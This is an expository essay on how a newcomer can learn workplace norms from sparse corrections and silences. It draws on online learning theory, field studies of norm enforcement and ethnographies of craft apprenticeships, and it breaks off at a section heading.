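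Ines could be bold and interrupt whenever at least one surviving candidate allows it. The true norm always survives, so she never keeps quiet needlessly, and every mistake she makes draws a correction. But each correction may now remove only one candidate, so she may need N − 1 corrections, or 49. This can happen if each candidate allows interruptions in only one half-hour of the week, different for each candidate, because she may try 49 wrong half-hours before she knows the right one. If each candidate instead forbids only one half-hour, a single correction identifies the norm. In either case, a learner who heard about every mistake, including needless silences, would make at most one.

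She could also be timid and never interrupt anyone. She would then receive no corrections and learn nothing, though she would look like a model colleague to Karl.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long found a way between boldness and timidity. Start with any learner that, if it heard about all its mistakes, would make at most M₊ wrong interruptions and M₋ needless silences. As Raman and colleagues report, a randomised version that hears only about its interruptions makes on average at most

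M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

mistakes over T occasions. The square root comes from a trade-off. Whenever the original learner would keep quiet, Ines interrupts anyway with some small probability p. These tests cost her at most about pT unwelcome interruptions. Each needless silence now lasts about 1/p occasions before a test exposes it, which costs up to M₋/p in all. The total is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), and then each of the two costs is √(T·M₋).

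For the halving algorithm with 50 candidates, M₊ and M₋ are both at most 5. Over 500 occasions the formula gives 5 + 2√2500 = 105 mistakes, which is worse than the 49 that boldness guarantees. With a million candidates the formula gives about 214. Boldness then guarantees nothing, since Ines could be wrong on all 500 occasions and still have most of her list left. So random testing helps most when the learner starts with many candidates.

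Ines can plan her tests without tossing coins. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that a learner that uses no randomness can still learn whatever a randomised one can, with a somewhat weaker guarantee. She can also choose when to test, for example by saving a doubtful question for a day when Karl seems relaxed. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies learners that choose the order in which they face n cases. Depending on the set of candidates, the number of mistakes is constant, grows no faster than log n, grows roughly as √n, or grows in proportion to n.

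Choosing the order of tests doesn't always help much. Suppose Ines faces 100 occasions, ten each of ten kinds, and at most one kind allows interruptions. If she tests every kind once by interrupting, she may be corrected ten times. If she leaves a kind untested and it was the one that allowed interruptions, she has kept quiet needlessly ten times. In either case she can make ten mistakes, the square root of the number of occasions, whatever order she chooses.

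All these models count a tactless interruption and a needless silence as one mistake each, which seems wrong for most offices. Karl gets over a tap on the shoulder quickly, but he may not get over losing the contract. The mistakes affect the newcomer differently, because she suffers the embarrassment of a correction, while the lost contract mostly hurts Karl. If newcomers test less than the formula recommends, this may be part of the reason.

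### When only a few features matter

So far Ines has started with a list of 50 norms. Suppose instead that she describes each situation by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the colleague has headphones on, whether the matter is urgent and whether it is before noon. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and an arbitrary norm could assign any verdict to each. No learner can guarantee fewer than 1,024 mistakes, because whatever it answers for a new combination, some norm that fits all the earlier corrections makes that answer wrong. At one mistake per working day, 1,024 mistakes would take Ines more than four years.

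The real norm is much simpler. Ines may interrupt if the colleague has no headphones on or if the matter is urgent, and nothing else makes a difference. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm learns rules like this, where any one of several conditions is enough. If k of n features matter, it makes at most 2k·log₂ n + 2 mistakes. Here k is 2, and n is 20 because each of the ten features Ines notices must be counted along with its opposite, such as "headphones" and "no headphones". That gives at most 19 mistakes. If she noticed a thousand features instead of ten, the limit would rise only to 45. Littlestone also proved that when Winnow is tuned to the number of relevant features, no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor.

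Winnow gives each feature a starting weight of 1. The learner adds up the weights of the features present and interrupts if the total reaches a threshold, here 10. If the interruption was wrong, none of those features is enough to allow interrupting, so the learner sets their weights to zero. If keeping quiet was wrong, at least one of the features present must have been enough, so the learner doubles their weights.

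This works badly in the office. On Monday ten of the twenty features are present, the total is exactly 10, and Ines taps Karl on the shoulder. He says "No", which sets the weights of those ten features to zero, including "before noon" and "about stationery". One correction has almost completely silenced her, because the other ten weights are still 1 and the total can now reach 10 only if all ten features that were absent on Monday are present. If the next situation is the same as Monday's but urgent, the weight of "urgent" has to double from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 before she will interrupt, so someone has to tell her four times that she should have spoken up.

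Winnow's limit of 19 mistakes therefore depends on people correcting needless caution, which accounts for nearly half of the mistakes the limit allows. Without those corrections, Ines would sometimes have to speak when she would otherwise stay silent, as in apple tasting, and her expected number of mistakes would again grow with the number of occasions.

### What "message me instead" adds

When Karl says "message me instead", he names a better act without claiming it is the best. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, built a model around responses like this. They had search engines and film recommendations in mind, and conjectured that the model would also suit personal robots.

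In each round, the learner sees a situation x and picks an act y. The user replies with an act ȳ that is somewhat better. The model assumes that the value of an act is a weighted sum of its features, w*·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) lists the features of doing y in situation x and w* holds the user's true weights, which the learner never sees. Shivaswamy and Joachims's algorithm, the Preference Perceptron, starts with all its own weights w at zero and always picks the act with the highest score. After each reply it makes the update

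w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y).

The subtraction cancels whatever the two acts have in common. Tapping Karl about printer paper on Monday morning and messaging him instead share the person, the topic and the hour, so only the weights for tapping and messaging change. Ines also learns about headphones only if her list of features includes "tapping someone in headphones", because the correction then lowers that weight. If the list has just "tapping", she will start messaging everybody, whether or not they are wearing headphones.

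The model measures regret, meaning how much worse the learner's act was than the best one available. If each suggestion closes at least a fraction α of that gap, the average regret over T rounds is at most

2R‖w*‖ / (α√T),

where R limits the size of the feature lists and ‖w*‖ is the length of the vector of true weights. The proof compares two rates of growth. The length of w can grow only about as fast as √T. But every suggestion also moves w towards w* by as much as the suggestion improves on the learner's act, so the improvements can't add up to more than that length allows. To halve the guaranteed regret, Ines needs four times as many suggestions. If Karl's suggestions close only half as much of the gap, she also needs four times as many to reach the same guarantee.

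Suggestions that fall short of α add a further term to the bound, and some do fall short in practice. Shivaswamy and Joachims used the clicks of 16 students searching with Google to infer rankings intended to improve on the originals. The inferred rankings were better for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent. Search results are very different from office manners, but Karl's advice may well be of similarly mixed quality.

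It matters a great deal that Karl makes clear which of the two acts was better. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies learners who hear only that two cases differ, as if the office manager told Ines that one of the two things she did this morning was fine and the other wasn't, without saying which. Such remarks alone would not let anyone tell a norm from its exact opposite.

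Even if Karl names the best act every time, Ines's guaranteed average regret can't shrink faster than 1/√T. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this by constructing a series of situations that have no features in common, so nothing Ines learned earlier applies to the next one. Their model assumes that the user replies whenever a better act exists. If Ines stayed at her desk needlessly, Karl would have to walk over and say "you could have asked me". This assumption removes the apple-tasting problem, but most colleagues don't behave that way.

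### What Gold proved

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a theorem about language learning that people often cite to show that learners need corrections. Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. The learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from the target language, in which every sentence of the language appears at least once, and guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if from some point on its guess is right and never changes, which Gold called identification in the limit. If we apply this to norms, allowed acts take the place of sentences, and Ines now only watches her colleagues behave acceptably.

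Suppose she thinks it may be fine to interrupt people during the first minute after they put their headphones on, before they are absorbed in their work. Or the limit may be two minutes, three, or any other number, or there may be no limit. A proof in Johnson's *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (2004) applies directly to this case. Suppose we show her interruptions from the first minute until she guesses "one minute", then add some from the second minute until she guesses "two minutes", and so on. If she keeps changing her guess forever, she sees every interruption that "no limit" allows without ever settling on it. If she stops changing her guess at some stage, the examples she receives from then on belong to a norm that she never settles on. So whatever her strategy, she can fail to learn at least one norm on her list.

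Johnson corrects several misreadings of the theorem. It applies to every learner whose candidates include a series like this one, even learners with strong biases or sophisticated strategies. It concerns the whole collection of candidates, so it doesn't mean that any single norm is too complicated to learn. Dana Angluin later found the exact condition for success, which Li, Jiang and colleagues restate. Each candidate needs some finite set of examples that no narrower candidate also covers. "No limit" has no such set, because any finite set of interruptions falls within some number of minutes. But every finite list of candidates meets the condition, so Ines could eventually identify the norm among her 50 candidates just by watching, provided she sees every kind of allowed act.

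Gold also proved that a learner who sees every case, labeled allowed or forbidden, can identify the target in any collection of candidates that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains the method. The learner always guesses the lowest-numbered candidate that fits every case so far. Eventually the cases rule out every wrong candidate numbered below the true one, and from then on the learner guesses the true one.

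Corrections supply the forbidden cases that watching lacks, but Gold's positive result needs allowed cases as well. A learner who received only examples of forbidden acts would face the original problem in reverse. The rule might be to leave people alone for their first minute in headphones, their first two minutes, and so on, or for as long as the headphones are on. The same proof shows that no strategy for learning from offences alone works for all of these possible rules. Ines avoids this problem because interruptions that nobody objects to give her allowed cases, but only for things she dares to try.

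Gold's theorem also puts no limit on how many examples a learner may need. Johnson shows that if two candidates overlap at all, no fixed number of examples can guarantee that a learner has identified the right one, since every example might come from the overlap. Partly for this reason, Johnson thinks the theorem implies little about how children learn to speak. The theorem also allows the examples to arrive in any order, however unhelpful. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) shows that under fairly mild assumptions about how examples are generated, a learner can identify probability distributions over languages from positive examples alone. If Ines's colleagues often interrupted people in their first five minutes and never afterwards, she would be right to suspect a limit, although Gold's model wouldn't justify that suspicion.

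### What the prior has to supply

Each of these guarantees relies on something that Ines did not get from corrections. The halving algorithm needs a list that contains the true norm. If the norm isn't on the list, corrections may rule out every candidate. Winnow and the Preference Perceptron need features that make the norm simple. "Urgent" counted above as one yes-or-no feature, although the staff can't define it. A learner who had to work out urgency from tone of voice, clients' names and dates in the calendar would need more corrections, because the rule would have many more relevant features.

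The choice of features even affects which norms count as simple. Suppose a learner's basic vocabulary includes the feature "in headphones this week, or without them after that". This learner can express the absurd norm with one feature but needs several to express the real one. Past corrections fit both norms equally well, so they can't show which vocabulary is better.

The mathematics doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, because Littlestone assumes from the start that a single function gives the correct response to every case, which is exactly what the sceptic doubts. Suppose Ines wonders whether the norm covers headphones that are on but unplugged. The sceptic asks what, in everything Karl has ever said, done or thought, could make one answer correct, not how Ines could discover it.

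Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein though few commentators agree, accepts that no such fact exists. We say that someone means addition by "plus" if their answers agree with ours. If that is right, Ines only has to ignore the strange candidates that her colleagues ignore, without refuting them, and sort situations roughly as they do. This is probably enough for someone who moves from an office down the road, who may then need only one or two corrections. It doesn't help a blank learner, for whom the remaining candidates are still evenly split on every new case, or settle cases like the lit birthday candles if the colleagues themselves would sort them differently.

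## How often are people corrected, and what does silence tell a learner?

Outside the ideal office, colleagues let many things pass. If Ines interrupts Tomasz and he simply answers her, there may be no norm against interrupting, or he may have decided that the interruption wasn't worth mentioning. How much she can conclude from his silence depends on how often people speak up when someone breaks a norm. Several researchers have measured this by breaking norms themselves.

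### Staged violations in stations and streets

In *Norm enforcement in the city* (2012), Balafoutas and Nikiforakis staged 300 violations in the main underground station in Athens. In half of them, an experimenter stood still on the left side of an escalator, where people expect to be able to walk past. In the other half, the experimenter dropped a bottle or some paper in front of a single approaching passenger. Passengers enforced the escalator norm in 19.3 per cent of cases and the littering norm in only 4 per cent. The escalator figure leaves out people who gave up after the experimenter ignored their first request. Including them raises it to about 25 per cent, which is the more relevant figure here because a newcomer would learn from the first request.

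Later studies of littering found similar rates. Joël Berger and Debra Hevenstone repeated the experiment in front of crowds of commuters. The rate of direct challenges was 10 per cent in Switzerland and 4 per cent in New York, according to Fradera (2016), *Researchers chucked litter on the streets of New York and Bern*, so a larger audience evidently doesn't guarantee a correction. In the biggest of these experiments, Winter and Zhang (2018), in *Social norm enforcement in ethnically diverse communities*, had actors drop a coffee cup near metro entrances in Bonn and Cologne 3,249 times. Passers-by reprimanded them in 10.2 per cent of trials, although 55.5 per cent of people surveyed in the same neighbourhoods said they would. Berger (2023) also found direct enforcement rare in both neighbourhoods studied.

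People have more to gain from correcting a co-worker than a stranger in a station, because they have to live with the co-worker's behaviour. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) asked 257 Dutch adults every evening for two weeks whether anyone had done something they thought wrong (*Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*). Participants reported about 1,500 violations by family, friends, co-workers and strangers. They said they had confronted the offender in 35.4 per cent of all cases, and in 42.6 per cent of those where they were present.

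These rates are probably too high for the norms Ines has to learn. The survey asked about the most important violation of the day, which would seldom be something as minor as a tap on the shoulder. The participants also described their own conduct, and answering the same questions every evening may have made them more inclined to intervene.

### Sanctions that the offender may miss

Molho's participants gossiped about the offender in 44.1 per cent of cases and avoided her in 34.8 per cent. The offender learns nothing from gossip unless it gets back to her. Avoidance affects her directly, but she may not notice it or know the reason for it.

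Withholding help can convey little to the person being punished, as an experiment at two railway stations in Cologne suggests. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, had an actor drop litter beside a waiting passenger and, some seconds later, spill books from her bag. About 12 per cent of passengers helped her pick them up, compared with 42.9 per cent when she had not littered in the same researchers' earlier experiment, *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* (2014). Many passengers were therefore punishing her, but she could hardly have known it, since most people don't help anyway. If she had thought it 50 per cent likely that she had done something wrong, one unhelpful passenger should have raised that only to about 61 per cent.

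The chance to withhold help also made passengers less likely to reprimand the actor, which they did in 19.8 per cent of trials without the books and 9.4 per cent of trials with them. If offices work the same way, colleagues who can quietly stop inviting Ines to lunch will correct her less often.

Moderators of online communities often delete a comment without explaining why. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2018) studied more than two million comments removed by moderators from 100 Reddit communities. They trained a classifier for each community, compared the results, and found that some norms, such as the one against personal attacks, held almost everywhere, while others were specific to one or a few communities. An ordinary user has to work out the same norms from a handful of removals. Like Karl's bare "No", a removal shows the user which comment was wrong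 but not why, and a user who doesn't go back to look may never find out that it happened.

Wynn and colleagues cite the Reddit study as a parallel to their experiment with language models, in which silence is the sanction. Ines therefore has to work out whether a silent colleague has no objection or has stopped speaking to her.

### Why people say nothing

Balafoutas and Nikiforakis also surveyed passengers in Athens. Among those who said that a violation would bother them but that they wouldn't confront anyone, 60.8 per cent gave fear of retaliation as a reason. In an office, a colleague is more likely to retaliate by sulking than with violence, but the sulking can last for years.

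Rank also affects who gets corrected. Molho and colleagues found that people with less power than the offender confronted less and gossiped more. A new director could interrupt people in headphones for years without being told not to, while an intern might be told on the first day. Participants were also more likely to confront people they valued, as measured by how much of ten euros they would give up to benefit that person. Ines has little power, which should bring her more corrections, but nobody knows her well enough yet to value her much.

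Politeness discourages corrections even when nobody fears a quarrel. According to the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, a criticism threatens the other person's "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. The threat grows with the distance between the two people, the hearer's power over the speaker, and how serious their culture considers the act. As it grows, speakers move from plain statements to hints, and eventually to saying nothing. Karl may mean "Busy morning, isn't it?" as a correction, but Ines may miss the hint and just agree that the morning is busy.

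People hold back from correcting even slips of the tongue. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks analysed recordings of ordinary talk in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977). Listeners who noticed a mistake usually gave the speaker a moment to correct it. If the speaker didn't, they tended to prompt ("Thursday?") and let the speaker supply the right word. Outright corrections were much rarer and often hedged.

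The study was about problems in speaking and understanding, so it doesn't directly show how people respond to bad manners. But if Karl responds to them the same way, he will raise an eyebrow and wait for Ines to realise what she has done. That works well with a colleague who has briefly forgotten the norm, but badly with one who never knew it.

Schegloff and colleagues noticed that adults correct children more freely, and suggested that correction by others may be a way of dealing with people who are still learning. The Athens survey offers some support, since respondents who thought more passengers knew a norm were less willing to enforce it, though the correlation was weak (−0.18). If colleagues make similar allowances, Ines will get most of her corrections while she is obviously new. Their silence in her first month would then be better evidence that she is doing nothing wrong than silence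 in her third year.

### The arithmetic of silence

Suppose Ines thinks it equally likely that a norm exists and that it doesn't. If it exists, each violation has a chance c of drawing a correction, independently of the others. If it doesn't, nobody ever objects. After she has done the thing n times without a correction, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the norm exists as

(1 − c)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − c)ⁿ).

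If c is 10 per cent, ten violations of a real norm would all go uncorrected about 35 per cent of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The probability that the norm exists therefore falls only to 0.35/1.35, or about 26 per cent. The table applies the formula to some of the rates above and to an imaginary office where people correct 80 per cent of violations.

| Chance that a violation draws a correction | Probability of the norm after 3 silences | After 10 silences | Silences needed to bring it below 1% |
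|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (littering in Athens) | 47% | 40% | 113 |
| 10% (littering in Bonn and Cologne) | 42% | 26% | 44 |
| 19% (escalators in Athens) | 34% | 10% | 22 |
| 43% (violations witnessed by Dutch participants) | 16% | 0.4% | 9 |
| 80% (imaginary strict office) | 0.8% | almost 0 | 3 |

The earlier guarantees about numbers of mistakes assumed that every offence is corrected, so a single silence would show that an act was acceptable. At the correction rates for littering, Ines would have to do something dozens of times without being corrected before she could be confident that it was acceptable.

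A correction is much stronger evidence than a silence. Suppose people object to 10 per cent of violations and, because they are tired or have misunderstood, to 1 per cent of innocent acts. One correction then makes the odds that the norm exists ten times higher. Each silence multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, so it takes about 24 silences to cancel one correction.

### Assuming the wrong rate

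Ines doesn't know the correction rate, and she may assume it is the same as at her last job. Suppose she comes from the strict office and the true rate here is 10 per cent. After three interruptions without a complaint, she is more than 99 per cent sure that interrupting is fine. But if there is a norm against it, three violations would still go uncorrected 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), so she would usually reach this wrong conclusion. Someone who moves from this office to the strict one would be too cautious. After ten silences there, they would still think the norm 26 per cent likely, when it is practically ruled out, and might stop interrupting people for no reason.

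A learner can't tell from silence alone whether there is no norm or one that nobody enforces aloud. Suppose she starts out thinking a norm is as likely to exist as not, and allows a one-in-five chance that her colleagues would never mention it if it did. However long the silence lasts, the probability of the norm can't fall below 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 per cent. She could get a better idea of how often her colleagues correct people by watching what happens when somebody breaks a norm she already knows, such as by leaving old fish in the fridge, but then she would no longer be learning from corrections alone.

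An average rate can also hide large differences between people. If one of Ines's ten colleagues corrects every violation and the other nine never correct any, the average is 10 per cent. If she picks one colleague at random and interrupts that person ten times without a complaint, the probability of the norm falls only from 50 to 47 per cent, because she has probably picked someone who never complains. If she interrupts each of the ten once and nobody objects, she can be certain there is no such norm. The formula gives 26 per cent in both cases, because it treats the ten silences as independent.

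Rates also depend on who breaks the norm. Winter and Zhang's passers-by reprimanded actors with a visible migration background in 15.3 per cent of trials and native German actors in 7.1 per cent. After ten uncorrected violations, a learner with a visible migration background should still think the norm 16 per cent likely to exist, and a native German learner should think it 32 per cent likely. Passers-by who themselves appeared to have a migration background reprimanded native German actors least often, in 3.9 per cent of trials. Winter and Zhang attribute the pattern to differences in social status. A learner from a minority thus gets more corrections, but has more reason to wonder whether the violation was what prompted them.

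### Taking the rest as permitted

People seem to fill the gaps with a general assumption, and don't usually calculate any of this. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Gerald Gaus (2018) asked American adults about a farm where mice have to follow a rule book. Participants inferred that a third barn was allowed when the book named two barns that mice must not enter, and that it was forbidden when the book named two that mice may enter.

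Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the experiment with 80 adults, who rated from 1 to 6 how permissible it was to visit the unmentioned barn. The average rating was 5.74 after two prohibitions and 1.93 after two permissions. Both inferences make sense if a knowledgeable teacher chose the examples, because a teacher who wanted to be brief would list the prohibitions where most things are allowed and the permissions where most things are forbidden.

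By this reasoning, Ines should become bolder about everything Karl didn't mention if he says "No", and more cautious about it if he says "Message me instead", which is closer to a permission.

But the analogy is loose, because participants knew from the story that the book had only two rules, whereas nobody has told Ines that she has heard all of the office's norms. Karl also didn't choose his corrections to teach her those norms. They depend on what she happened to do in front of him and whether he felt like mentioning it. A gap in his corrections is therefore weaker evidence of permission than a gap in the rule book, and the table shows how strong that evidence is. Some robot designers have similarly assumed that a person who doesn't intervene approves.

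### Norms that people seldom enforce aloud

People correct violations less often when there is no obvious victim. Molho's participants felt equally inclined to punish whether a violation had affected them or somebody else, but they were much more likely to confront the offender when they were the victims. Karl will probably respond if someone takes his chair, but leaving the kitchen in a mess wrongs everyone slightly, and each person can leave the complaint to somebody else.

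People don't reliably correct violations of more important norms more often. In Cologne, passengers judged it worse to throw down a large bag of rubbish than a coffee cup, but they reprimanded the actor in about 14 per cent of trials with the bag and 15 per cent with the cup. In the Athens survey, 91 per cent said that littering would bother them quite a lot or a lot, against about 45 per cent for blocking the escalator, yet blocking the escalator drew almost five times as many reprimands as littering. A learner who ranked these two norms by how often passengers enforced them would put them in the wrong order.

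Duties are especially easy to miss. If Ines never asks Amara how her father's operation went, her mistake isn't visible at any particular moment, and Amara is unlikely to raise it. The usual way of filling gaps doesn't help either. Stegall's participants did not infer from prohibitions or permissions that visiting the third barn was obligatory (average ratings of 2.36 and 1.34 out of 6). A newcomer who reasons the same way from her corrections will learn what to avoid, but not that she was supposed to ask.

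Some norms forbid people to mention a violation. Suppose everyone gives about ten pounds when a colleague leaves, and Ines puts two in the envelope. Tomasz sees this, but telling her she gave too little would be at least as rude as giving too little. The correction rate for this norm is close to zero, so by the formula its probability stays near 50 per cent however many colleagues leave. Ines could keep giving two pounds until she leaves the job herself, when a small collection might be her first sign that the others disapproved.

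## What do craft apprentices learn from correction?

Anthropologists who have spent time in workshops report surprisingly few corrections, even though a master tailor loses money when an apprentice ruins a length of cloth, and the two will share a shop for years. *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice* (Lave, 1991) compares studies from Mexico, Africa and Hong Kong and finds that apprentices usually receive little praise or blame, because they and everyone around them can see from the work itself how they are getting on.

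### Tailors in Monrovia

The anthropologist Jean Lave studied Vai and Gola tailors in the capital of Liberia between 1973 and 1978. She reports in *Teaching, as Learning, in Practice* that about 250 masters and apprentices worked in the Tailors' Alley. They made cheap trousers on treadle machines, a pair or two at a time, and spent the day's profits on cloth for the next few pairs. An apprenticeship took about five years.

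Lave's later book with Etienne Wenger, *Situated Learning* (1991), describes the order in which apprentices learned, in passages that Artyom reprints in *Stories from "Situated Learning"*. They started with hats and children's underwear and ended with a formal suit called the Higher Heights. They learned the steps for each garment in reverse. They first sewed buttons and hemmed cuffs on trousers that someone else had cut and sewn, then learned to sew the pieces together, and finally learned to cut them out.

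Lave points out that this order spares apprentices failures, especially serious ones. They can move a badly placed button, but a badly cut leg wastes the cloth. By the time apprentices start cutting, they have handled many finished pairs of trousers and know why each piece has its shape. They have therefore ruled out most of the wrong ways to cut a leg without trying them, and they need fewer corrections.

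Apprentices can see many of the remaining mistakes in the garment without a master's help. If two pieces differ in length, for example, the seam puckers or one leg hangs lower than the other. A slightly more experienced apprentice was usually nearby too, because no master could afford to take on two beginners at once. Lave thinks much of what Western observers call teaching happens between such near equals, but says too little is known about how it happens.

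Besides sewing, the apprentices learned which clothes suited which people and occasions in Liberia, how to make a living, and what respect they owed a master. At least 85 per cent of those who started an apprenticeship completed it and went on working as tailors.

Lave (1977) also tested whether the tailors' skills transferred. *Tailor-made Experiments and Evaluating the Intellectual Consequences of Apprenticeship Training* describes asking them to estimate, in inches, the size of trouser waistbands, then loops of string, lengths of string and pieces of wood. The tailors already held contests to guess waistband sizes, so the first task was familiar. Preliminary results were consistent with the prediction that tailoring experience would help less as the tasks became less familiar.

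The experiments changed how the tailors did arithmetic. Lave (1980) reports in *What's Special about Experiments as Contexts for Thinking* that tailors who had been to school used school arithmetic in the tests and shop arithmetic in the shop. Those who hadn't been to school used a laborious version of shop arithmetic in the tests that Lave never saw them use at work. In the shop, a tailor busy with a customer would pass a sum to a colleague, and two or more people often checked an answer together. The experiments ruled this out. Arithmetic isn't a social norm, but tests of norm learning could have the same problem. A newcomer who handles most situations by first glancing at a colleague may do badly when tested alone.

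### Starting at the edge

Lave and Wenger call this kind of learning "legitimate peripheral participation". Newcomers may be present and do a small but real part of the group's work, and they take on more over time. Their main example of learning with little teaching comes from Brigitte Jordan's research on Maya midwives in Yucatán. A girl whose mother or grandmother is a midwife sits in the corner during massages and hears about difficult births. Later she carries messages and fetches supplies. After having a child herself, she may help support a woman in labour, and if she decides to become a midwife, she gradually takes over more of the work.

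The girl rarely asks questions, and her family may not think of any of this as teaching. Besides techniques, she learns that a midwife has to go out at all hours and what kinds of stories her clients tell. Corrections hardly appear in Jordan's description. But the girl has watched the work in her family since early childhood, and few newcomers to an office have had that kind of early exposure to their work.

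Newcomers to Alcoholics Anonymous are closer to Ines's position, since they join as adults. They have to learn to tell the story of their drinking the way the group expects. Carole Cain, who studied them, found that other members usually corrected a newcomer's story only when it contradicted the group's beliefs. Instead, later speakers took up the parts that fitted, added parallel episodes from their own lives, and ignored the rest.

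Ignoring only part of what a newcomer says gives them more information than ordinary silence does. If Ines makes four remarks in a meeting and her colleagues respond to three of them, she can compare the fourth with the others. But newcomers to Alcoholics Anonymous have also heard many complete stories from experienced members, and without those they might not know what was wrong with the part that everyone ignored.

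Corrections matter more among the US Navy quartermasters whom Edwin Hutchins studied. A team of six plots the ship's position as it enters harbour. Beginners take depth readings or bearings, and they move through the other jobs as they improve. Everyone further along has done the beginners' jobs, so several people can spot a beginner's mistake. At sea, a novice may perform all the duties of the watch while an experienced colleague stands by to help or take over. Two chiefs told Hutchins that they preferred trainees who hadn't been to navigation school, because the school left trainees with bad habits that the chiefs had to break.

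Lave and Wenger also describe an apprenticeship that failed. American supermarkets put apprentice butchers to work on meat-wrapping machines, and some stayed there for years. In some shops the machine stood where they couldn't see the experienced butchers cutting. When a manager told one apprentice to take some badly arranged trays back to the butchers, he was afraid to go in. He said he felt out of place and didn't know what to do there. He had missed the chance to learn the norms of the cutting room as well as how to cut meat.

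These apprentices couldn't watch others cut meat and didn't cut any themselves, so they made no cuts for anyone to correct. The case shows what happens when learners lose observation, practice and correction all at once, so it isn't evidence that corrections are useless to people who can't watch.

The sociologist Howard Becker thought apprenticeship had a more general weakness because apprentices have to take the initiative to get anyone to teach them. Lave replies that they seldom need to, because they can see the whole trade from the beginning and want to become like its masters. That seems right for the midwives, but Becker's worry is harder to dismiss for norms of conduct, because an apprentice who doesn't know a norm exists won't think to ask about it.

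### A centimetre out

Trevor Marchand worked as a labourer in Sana'a, the capital of Yemen, to see how builders there learned to put up minarets. *Moulding Minaret Makers* (Marchand, 1999) draws on thirteen months of fieldwork and two building projects. Margariti (2004) notes in a review of Marchand's later book that the builders had no engineers, drawn plans or formal technical training.

Marchand's *In the shadow of a master* describes one correction in detail. Muhammad al-Maswari, the chief mason, was laying bricks when he told Abdullah al-Samawi, the youngest qualified mason, that his bricks didn't follow the correct radius. Abdullah frowned but didn't argue. He checked the wall with a rope attached to a post at the centre of the tower and found that it leaned inwards by little more than a centimetre.

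Abdullah could already have used the rope to see both the direction and the size of his error. Muhammad's remark gave him a reason to use it at that moment. Abdullah's quiet response was also part of the job, since he had learned to accept such remarks from Muhammad without taking offence.

Abdullah's master and fellow masons already recognised him as an *ustadh*, or master builder. But a mason in Sana'a remained under his seniors until he had clients of his own, so they still corrected him. According to Marchand, a builder also had to learn to deal with customers, estimate costs, manage workers and picture the whole tower while working on one part of it, all of which took years on site.

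Marchand encountered one of the builders' unstated standards on his first visit. Muhammad led him up a staircase and out onto a circular wall sixty centimetres wide, with the stair-shaft on one side and a 35-metre drop on the other. Muhammad grinned when he saw that Marchand was comfortable there, and Marchand realised he had apparently passed a test. A visitor who clung to the staircase would probably have received a polite goodbye and no explanation.

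### Stealing with the eyes

Some masters make learning difficult on purpose. In *The Body Impolitic* (2004), the anthropologist Michael Herzfeld describes artisans in the Cretan town of Rethemnos whose apprentices had to "steal" the craft with their eyes. Masters gave them menial jobs, explained little and discouraged questions. The apprentices learned to watch closely while appearing uninterested. They also acquired cunning and a defiant manner, and Herzfeld argues that this training helped keep artisans on the margins of respectable society.

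In such a workshop, a learner who takes corrections at face value can be misled. Suppose a master snaps at a boy for staring at the master's hands. If the boy obeys, he will stop watching and learn little beyond sweeping. The master may well expect a promising boy to keep watching and hide it better, but no single rebuke could teach him that. He would have to notice that the older apprentices also look bored but have still learned to make shoes.

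*Stolen Knowledge* (Brown and Duguid, 1996) begins with the poet Rabindranath Tagore's recollection of a great musician who stayed in his family's house. The musician was determined to teach him music, "and consequently no learning took place", but Tagore did pick up some stolen knowledge from him in passing.

Japanese folk potters also expect apprentices to learn by watching. In the pottery town of Mashiko, John Singleton found that apprentices began with chores and then practised a single small form, such as a sake cup, over and over. A master might answer a question by asking why the apprentice hadn't been paying attention. This correction teaches a norm about when to ask, but the apprentice still has to find out what was wrong with the cup.

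### What clay can teach and what it can't

Potters, tailors and masons learn much of what they know about good work from their materials. In the ordinary sense, only people hold one another to norms, but when an apprentice's cup collapses on the wheel, the collapse is very like a correction.

Feedback from materials is in some ways better than feedback from colleagues. Clay that is too wet collapses no matter who throws it, while people often let a mistake pass. Materials can also reveal needless caution. A potter who fears making the walls too thin ends up with a heavy cup and can feel its weight. Ines gets no such feedback when she needlessly leaves Karl alone.

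Feedback from the materials may come late, however. Builders could finish a minaret that leans too far before it falls, so it is better to have Muhammad look at the bricks. Apprentices also can't learn from materials alone which of two serviceable results is acceptable. A cup may hold sake well and still look wrong to a potter in Mashiko. Marchand describes perfect alignment as necessary for a stable tower but also as a hallmark of the al-Maswari family's work, so Muhammad may have demanded some of that precision for the family's reputation. Norms of workmanship therefore depend partly on people, even where apprentices learn much from the bricks.

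Only people enforce norms of conduct, such as who may speak first, when to ask for help and what to keep secret, because breaking them doesn't damage the work. A Cretan shoemaker's apprentice who asks too many questions still makes shoes that last as long. If a potter's apprentice gives a glaze recipe to a rival workshop, the next firing turns out as well as the last. The master may never hear of it, and if he does, he is more likely to send the apprentice away than to correct him.

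Even masters can find it difficult to decide what to share. Younger members of the al-Maswari family preferred less strenuous and better-paid work, so Muhammad and his brother took on apprentices from outside the family. Muhammad knew that teaching them the family's knowledge undermined the basis of its fame. Such an apprentice might need considerable tact to know which questions were welcome.

Ines's headphones norm is about conduct. If she taps Karl and he loses his place in a spreadsheet, the resulting error will appear on his screen, possibly weeks later, and she will never see it.

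### The laser that wouldn't work

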